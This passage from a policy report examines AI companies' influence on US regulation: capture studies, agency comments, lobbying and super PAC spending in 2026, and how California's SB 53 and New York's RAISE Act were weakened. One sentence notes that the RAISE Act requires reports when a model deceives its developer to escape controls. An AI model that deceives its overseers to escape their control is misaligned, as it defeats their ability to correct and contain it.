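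- Against the revolving door, they suggest stricter reviews of conflicts of interest, training in AI for the officials who carry them out, and better pay for regulators.
- Against lobbying and donations, they suggest more disclosure, although most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough.

Many of the experts thought no targeted measure would do much about status and personal ties. Some remedies also have drawbacks, since limits on moving between industry and government can deprive a regulator of people who understand the technology, and wider consultation slows policy down. Wei and colleagues call their proposals preliminary, and interviews cannot show whether any of them would work.

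### Coding 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for patterns of influence in press coverage. They drew 25 articles at random from 100 about capture that researchers had deliberately collected in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around four events: the AI summit in Britain and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the summit in South Korea (April to June 2024) and the summit in France (January to March 2025).

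The team found the Reuters articles through Google News searches, which returned 24,629 results. They kept Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "openai", "summit" or "antitrust", which left 683, and picked 181 by hand as relevant and credible. They then sampled 75 in proportion to the number from each period. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coverage of the four events, but the team selected only the Reuters articles on that basis.

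Two members of the team read each article separately. They labelled what they found with 27 patterns in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying
- conflicting roles, such as the revolving door
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to set standards
- "elusion of law", which includes ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as playing down risks

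For each label, the two readers copied out the supporting passage, and they paraphrased any argument against regulation in the article. They then discussed their differences and dropped a label if either still found the evidence insufficient.

Before these discussions, the two readers had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, at least one but not all of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same patterns for 35. In one case, only one reader labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of government. The team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. The final counts therefore depend heavily on what the readers agreed in discussion.

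Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture patterns, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. They found no pattern in 11 of the Reuters articles. Influence over knowledge and public debate was the most common group of patterns, appearing in 55 of the 100 articles, and elusion of law was second. Forty-nine articles contained arguments that the team regarded as justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

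These results depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appears in 24% and 5% respectively. Lobbying appears in about 12% of all 100 articles, but the figure would have been about 21% if the team had used equal numbers from each set. The Reuters figure is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but it contrasts with the 13 interviews in which experts stressed advocacy. Journalists rarely attend private meetings, so their reports will miss much of this advocacy.

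Some of the 249 instances are not attempts to influence policy. A company that breaks privacy law, for example, has ignored a rule but not changed it. The breach could contribute to capture if the company had persuaded officials not to enforce the law, but the label for the breach does not show whether it had. Another pattern, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat the industry's positions. A minister who complains about red tape may have got the idea from a lobbyist or may have already held that view for decades.

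A count of press reports is also a poor measure of effects on rules. Suppose one developer campaigns loudly against an audit clause, gets 12 articles written about it, and loses. Another persuades a working group to delete a reporting clause, and no journalist notices. The count would be higher for the developer that failed. If Culpepper is right that business does best when few people are watching, this kind of error will be common.

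The same problem affects comparisons over time. The average number of patterns per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the French summit. Companies may have become more active, or Reuters may have covered different subjects or reported on influence more closely.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the patterns affected regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. They may be right, but they need other evidence to show it. The list of patterns is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for when examining a particular law.

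### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Comments to federal agencies leave a written record. When an agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments earlier, while still gathering information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies can gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material.

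*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined which commenters supply evidence on AI policy. It covered 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies, all strongly related to AI and all followed by a government response, such as a report or guidance. These had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as duplicates, supplementary documents and files without readable text. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other type of commenter.

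A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. The researchers checked it against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. It found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and 18% to 20% of what it extracted was wrong. These errors matter less when comparing groups, provided they are about equally common in each. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared six types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

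Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of commenter except individuals. By these estimates, a business comment of typical length cited about four sources. A trade association comment of the same length cited nearly seven, one from a government body or civil society group about nine, and one from a university almost ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

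Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and their associations making the legal case. Anyone who read only the companies' comments would therefore underestimate the evidence that industry as a whole submits.

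The researchers did not find that businesses cited their own work more than others did, although they had expected to and an earlier study of the food industry had found this pattern. Among 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them (13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) accounted for 55% of all such citations. However, when businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

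Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone enable information capture. Their data count against one version of this idea, in which companies overwhelm agencies by supplying more formal evidence per comment than anyone else. The data do not rule out other versions. A developer can describe unpublished test results without citing anything. Nine of Wei's interviewees worried about developers withholding information, which comments would not reveal. Tran and colleagues also removed near-identical comments from organised campaigns, which are one way to flood an agency, because earlier work had found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Their results therefore cannot add to that finding.

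The term "honest brokers" in the title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who used it for experts who widen the range of options, in contrast to "issue advocates", who argue for one. Tran and colleagues classify businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because the latter cite many kinds of source. But the data do not record which policies a comment supported, and a group that cites varied sources in favour of a single ban is still an issue advocate by Pielke's definition.

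Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments made a difference, because many of the 40 proposals and requests had not led to a regulation. They summarise research outside AI that compared comments with final rules. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues concluded that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore weak evidence that the company got the change it wanted.

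### How to test for an effect

All three studies describe attempts at influence, but none shows what policymakers would have done without those attempts. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires that comparison, because it calls for evidence that deliberate industry action helped move policy away from the public interest.

A study of a safety bill could meet the standard in five steps:

1. The researchers write down the bill's public purpose, such as early warning of dangerous failures. Reviewers who do not know who lobbied for what then score each draft of each clause by how well it serves that purpose.
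2. The researchers collect every request to change a clause, from comments, lobbying records, meeting diaries and emails. They include requests that failed, and they also track clauses that no company tried to change.
3. They compare the clauses that companies tried to weaken with the rest.
4. They look for a place or period in which companies had less access for reasons unrelated to the bill.
5. They check what the companies intended, using internal documents or testimony.

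A hypothetical example shows why the third step is not enough. Suppose a bill has 40 clauses and companies ask the legislature to weaken 20 of them. The legislature weakens 12 of those 20 and 5 of the other 20. If companies had picked their targets at random, about 5 of their 20 targets would have been weakened without lobbying, and lobbying would account for the other 7. But companies do not pick at random, and they may concentrate on clauses that legislators already dislike because these are the easiest to defeat.

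Suppose a second state considers the same bill in a year when an unrelated ethics scandal keeps the industry's lobbyists out of the legislature. If that state weakens 9 of the same 20 clauses, lobbying accounts for only about 3 of the 12 clauses weakened in the first state. This estimate assumes that the two legislatures would otherwise have acted alike, so researchers would want several such pairs. Several pairs would also help show that the shift is consistent or repeated, as Carpenter and Moss require.

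The scoring in the first step distinguishes capture from good advice. If engineers persuade a committee to narrow an unworkable reporting duty, the clause should score higher afterwards. The fifth step distinguishes capture from honest error, since a company may sincerely believe that a harmful change would improve the law. However, internal documents that show what the company believed are hard to get.

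Agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often, is the hardest to test in this way. If companies convince officials early on that the law should cover only businesses that use AI models, no draft will contain a duty on developers, so researchers will have no clause to score. One of the European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the period before the first draft might be the most important. To study that period, researchers would need officials' early notes, including records of the options they rejected and the meetings they held before rejecting them.

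## Lobbying and election money

Private meetings between lobbyists and legislators rarely leave a public record, but US law requires disclosure of some political spending. Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending each quarter, and election committees must report their donors and spending. These records show how much AI companies and their executives put into politics, but not what they got in return.

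### Federal lobbying in 2026

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, analysed the previous quarter's spending in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

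| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | almost $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million | less than Meta |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | less than Meta |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

By Issue One's count, the six companies were paying 324 federal lobbyists by the second quarter of 2026, including 111 who worked for Alphabet. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had none. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the first half of 2026 nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

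Meta still spent slightly more in the third quarter than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. These figures seem to fit Olson's theory that the largest members of a group carry more than their share of the cost, but they are a poor test of it because the companies lobby on much besides AI safety. Nvidia, for example, lobbied on 6G networks and quantum computing that quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

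Published totals for the same companies and months also disagree. The three filings for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, gives about $7.5 million. The companies' different accounting methods cannot explain the gap, contrary to Infobae's account, because the filed figures already reflect those methods.

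A better explanation, based on Nvidia's figures, is that the higher counts may include the separate reports in which outside lobbying firms state what each client paid them. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. But according to UA.News, Nvidia had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third quarter of that year, so its own filings can add up to at most $5.4 million (2 + 1.25 + 2.15). A company normally includes its payments to outside firms in its own total, so adding the firms' reports would count some of the money twice, and $5.79 million is therefore the safer figure.

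The total is much larger when payments are counted by subject. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis in Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

All these sums are small for the companies that pay them. Infobae puts Nvidia's market value at close to $6 trillion, so Nvidia's record quarter of lobbying cost about 36 cents per million dollars of market value. The company could spend a hundred times as much if it expected the extra money to help, so its lobbying total is a poor guide to how much it has at stake.

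### What lobbying disclosures leave out

GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a review by Congress's audit office, explains that an organisation with at least one lobbyist on staff must register and then file regular reports. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave a single sum, $1.56 million, and a long list of subjects that includes export controls, military procurement, health care, children's online safety and "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The report does not divide the money among these subjects, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic spent $50,000 or $1 million on safety legislation.

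For most of the subjects, Anthropic also did not state what it wanted. It named the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies it had contacted, but did not name any legislator or official. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying reports in general do not show whether a company supported or opposed a provision, or whether it succeeded. For example, Issue One alleges that Meta tried behind the scenes to add legal immunity for its industry to a children's safety bill, but Meta's quarterly lobbying total would not show this.

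The reports are more useful on the revolving door. Three of the seven lobbyists in Anthropic's filing had to declare past government posts. One had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

Comparisons between companies are also rough, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. Only the tax-code definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public.

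A good deal of political money never appears in lobbying reports:

- Executives: the law generally treats people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who dines with the president usually falls below that. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI.
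- Gifts: Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the White House ballroom, a project of President Trump's, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the president's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.
- State politics: Google, Meta and other technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California races in 2026, as Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*.

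### The two election networks

Most of the explicitly AI-motivated spending in the 2026 congressional elections came from two networks of super PACs. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They buy their own advertisements for or against candidates but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that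 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

Each network runs one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. This lets it appeal to either party's primary voters under a name that suits them, and gain allies in Congress whichever party wins. Leading the Future's Republican arm, for example, is called American Mission.

Both networks also have affiliates that are not super PACs. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would preempt state rules. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First. Such nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so voters know of Anthropic's gift mainly because the company announced it.

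Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections. Such a condition may not prevent a donation from increasing election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to spend half on issue advertising and half on elections. If a company gives it another $5 million for issue advertising only, the nonprofit can move its own $5 million from issue advertising to elections without breaking the condition.

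Public First, the network that favours regulation, probably spent more than its rival in the congressional elections. That is at odds with a common complaint, made to POGO by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But Public First's money comes partly from a frontier developer, and Stigler would ask whether the rules the network supports would also suit that developer.

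### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first announced target and started a multimillion-dollar campaign against him. According to Lau and colleagues, the group called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership.

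Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The candidate whom Leading the Future opposed lost, but it is unclear whether the group's spending was the reason, because Public First spent almost twice as much on the other side. Attack advertisements may work better than supportive ones, or voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need polls from before the first advertisements, or a comparison of voters who saw many of them with similar voters who saw few.

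The defeat also did little for Leading the Future's aims in Congress, because the seat went to another candidate who favours AI safety. At most, the $8.1 million bought a warning to legislators elsewhere who might sponsor a bill like the RAISE Act. But the campaign also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Sledge suggests that the race may have made the industry less visible for the rest of the campaign.

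### How much the networks spent

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from $59 million to well over $100 million, depending on who counted, when, and what they included.

| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, from federal election records, late October | Both networks: $50.7 million in primaries and $8.5 million before the general election | $59.2 million |
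| Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, early November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| Public First's own figure, after the election | Public First | more than $63 million |
| NDTV Profit's report, after the election | Leading the Future | at least $54 million |

The first row combines figures from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The networks probably spent some of the difference between the first two rows in the last days of the campaign. The last two rows add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's count. A network's own total can include state races and general advertising, which a count of House and Senate races leaves out. For example, Leading the Future's advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, cost more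 than $2 million and would not belong in the tracker's total.

Counts of spending on individual races also differ. For the Bores primary, Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. By either count, roughly two fifths of the networks' combined spending on primaries went to this one House race.

Fundraising totals include both donations and pledges. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, according to NDTV Profit, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan. It may not have spent all of the roughly $120 million difference, because donors can withdraw commitments, as Brockman did.

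These counts exclude Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer. He put more than $445 million into the elections, NDTV Profit reports, several times as much as both AI networks together. Musk has many political aims besides AI, so his whole sum should not be added to the AI total, though some of it may affect AI policy.

### What the win rates show

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85%) won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. NDTV Profit published these numbers before news organisations had called two of Leading the Future's races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate contest in Mississippi. The 41 may or may not count those two races as wins, so the final number could be anywhere from 39 to 43, or 81% to 90%.

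Neither rate measures what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. Imagine two funds:

- The first backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. Its advertisements change no votes. It can expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners out of 48, or 88%.
- The second backs 20 candidates who each have a 50% chance, and its advertisements raise that to 60%. It can expect 12 winners out of 20, or 60%.

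The second fund has put two more people into Congress, and the first has put in nobody. To measure the funds' effect, researchers would have to compare each election result with a forecast made before the money arrived.

Sledge matched federal records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 29 October. That is about $3 million of the $59.2 million in The Intercept's count. The share is not final, and it depends on the ratings. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million by Stan's count, or more than $4.1 million by NDTV Profit's, on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Both figures exceed $3 million, but much of the money may have been spent after 29 October, or the ratings may have treated a strongly Republican state as safe.

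The 5% also leaves out primaries, and in a safe district the primary is often the only competitive election. Most of the $50.7 million went to primaries whose outcome was in doubt. Public First helped Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, win a narrow primary in North Carolina. A network could therefore change who sits in Congress without spending anything on a close general election.

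### Access, votes and the unspent war chest

Researchers have better evidence that political money buys meetings than that it buys votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local campaign donors. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others. Because the offices were selected at random, the donations are the likely reason for the difference.

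Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donor's interests. Donors often give to legislators who already agree with them, so a legislator who takes an industry's money and votes its way might have voted that way without the money. Votes also come late in the legislative process, and a donor who persuades a committee chair to drop an audit clause from a bill doesn't need to change any floor votes.

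Interest groups can also influence legislators with money they never spend. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan modelled an interest group that threatens to fund a legislator's opponent. If the legislator gives in, the group keeps its money and no contribution appears in the records. The model also predicts that groups with narrow aims will give mainly to candidates who win easily, and House elections from 1984 to 1990 fitted this prediction. Super PACs did not exist then, but the pattern resembles Leading the Future's choice of safe seats.

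The AI networks copied this strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to Sledge, the method is to raise a huge fund, spend it against candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and give generously to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the banking committee, and he lost. The network spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit. Brown's defeat could make other legislators fear being targeted, whether or not the spending caused it.

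A political fund is less of a threat to each legislator when many defy it. Suppose a fund has $80 million and a serious campaign against one person costs $8 million, about what Leading the Future spent on Bores. The fund can pay for ten campaigns. If ten legislators sponsor safety bills, each can expect to become a target, but if a hundred do, the risk for each falls to one in ten. An incident that led many legislators to act at once would therefore weaken the threat even if no donor withdrew, but each legislator has a reason to let others go first.

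AI differs from cryptocurrency in ways that should weaken the threat. Culpepper would expect business to do well on crypto rules because few voters care about them. AI was drawing far more attention by late 2026, and a legislator whom Leading the Future attacks can hope for help from Public First. Two sponsors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with that help. Members of Congress also continue to propose rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

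Those bills are weak evidence against deterrence because a legislator risks little by introducing a bill. Fear of election spending could still have an effect later, when a chair declines to schedule a vote or a sponsor accepts a weaker text. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing legislators who face a difficult primary with colleagues who do not, before and after the campaign against Bores.

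Leading the Future may not need many allies to block AI regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that such regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. If 35 senators already oppose a bill, its opponents have to win over six more, while its supporters need 60 of the remaining 65. Matt Sledge, a reporter at The Intercept, thinks the money for safe seats may have been meant to win such allies, since having enough to block a law may be as useful as having enough to pass one. He and others also see the shift to safe seats as a retreat from voters who had come to dislike AI, and both explanations may be true.

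A super PAC cannot hold the candidates it supports to their promises. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who is among those Leading the Future has helped most, has called for "federal guardrails", which could mean anything from a light national standard to the strict law that the group's donors oppose. Donalds went further and came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had advertised for him. As governor he can sign or veto any AI bill that the Florida legislature passes.

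## What happened to AI safety bills before July 2026

State governors decided whether the best-known American AI safety bills of 2024 to 2026 became law. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one, and Kathy Hochul of New York signed another on the condition that legislators rewrite it. The governors of Connecticut and Illinois signed bills that trade groups opposed. Successive drafts show which duties were removed and roughly when, but finding out who asked for each change is much harder because sponsors and governors negotiate mostly in private.

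### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophic harm from large AI models. It covered the models' developers and the companies that supply the computing power to train them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to adopt safeguards and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers.

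Two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, backed California's SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill had 165 industry opponents, by the count in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation.

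In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

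Newsom's objection to size thresholds cannot fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has them. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Expert advice may have changed his mind. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to lead a study, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concluded that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary. Or he may have objected mainly to SB 1047's duties, which were heavier than SB 53's.

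| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm | Write, publish and follow a safety framework of the developer's own design |
| Shutdown | Be able to turn off models under the developer's control | No such duty |
| Suppliers of computing power | Covered | Not covered |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board; developers report to an existing state office |
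| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Any risk of serious harm | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law |

In July 2025, SB 53 was stricter than the version Newsom signed two months later. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The requirement would start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

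Amendments in the last weeks of the session removed the audits, cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, and allowed companies to redact trade secrets from their safety reports. Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model's code unless someone suffered physical harm. San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators replaced dozens of lines on whistleblowers between 2 and 5 September. Earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer.

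There is good evidence that companies asked for the whistleblower change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets or causing bad publicity. Gandhi had little reason to invent this pressure, since his group backed the bill, and he considered the companies' concern partly legitimate.

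The other cuts have no identified author. Wiener's office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and later endorsed it, as San Francisco Public Press reported in a second article. Wiener had invited companies to send suggestions. In July he announced that the text would "continue to change in response to feedback", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He later said that he could not recall the details of the September changes, and the legislature withheld his correspondence under an exemption in the state's open-records law.

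Some of SB 53 may reflect the expert study rather than lobbying. Bommasani and colleagues emphasised transparency, which fits a law about published plans and reports. But they also recommended outside evaluations and clear protection for whistleblowers, so their advice cannot explain why the legislature dropped the evaluations and narrowed the protection. A shortage of auditors does not explain the loss of the audits very well either, because the committee had already allowed more than four years for the shortage to ease.

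Fear of another veto is a more convincing alternative explanation. Wiener needed a signature from the governor who had rejected his previous bill, and he described SB 53 to colleagues as "light touch". A sponsor in that position might drop contested clauses without being lobbied. That would not explain why the governor might have refused a stronger bill.

San Francisco Public Press somewhat overstates how much protection whistleblowers lost. Its comparison of the two bills lists staff as unprotected before harm occurs, but SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The gap is in protection for disclosing smaller dangers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so an engineer's fear that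 a model will help kill 20 people does not meet it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act lost its strongest duties first in the legislature and then in a deal with the governor. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, would have required an annual independent audit and protected employees who report risks. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill in June. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to replace it, and in March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027.

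| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Replacement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers covered by the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
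| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Report if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of the cost of computing for training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

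For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million in the legislature, and then to $1 million in the deal with Hochul.

Cooley attributes the loss of the audit and the whistleblower section to the 2026 rewrite, but the text that legislators passed shows that both were already gone six months before Hochul negotiated over the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published the week after the vote, confirms this. It reports that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's other lead sponsor, said that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. If he was right, the public lost little when that section was removed.

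The change to incident reports matters more. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon. Under the passed bill, the developer would have had to tell the state within 72 hours, because the theft would be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the replacement, the developer has to report the theft only once it has caused a death or injury, when a warning is much less useful.

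Developers must still report one kind of event before anyone is harmed. They must disclose that a model has deceived the developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

#### The deal with Hochul

New York governors have an unusual power to negotiate changes to bills that have already passed. They can offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second one with the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. No rule forces legislators to keep the promise, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken one. Governor Hochul had used this method on about one in seven bills.

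In December 2025, New York's governor proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky first reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the reported alternative was a veto.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes several points that legislators won back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, rather than the 15 days in Hochul's draft. Their plans must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law's filing requirements and can write further rules, which California's law does not allow. Bores said the deal proved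 that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety.

#### Who wanted the rewrite

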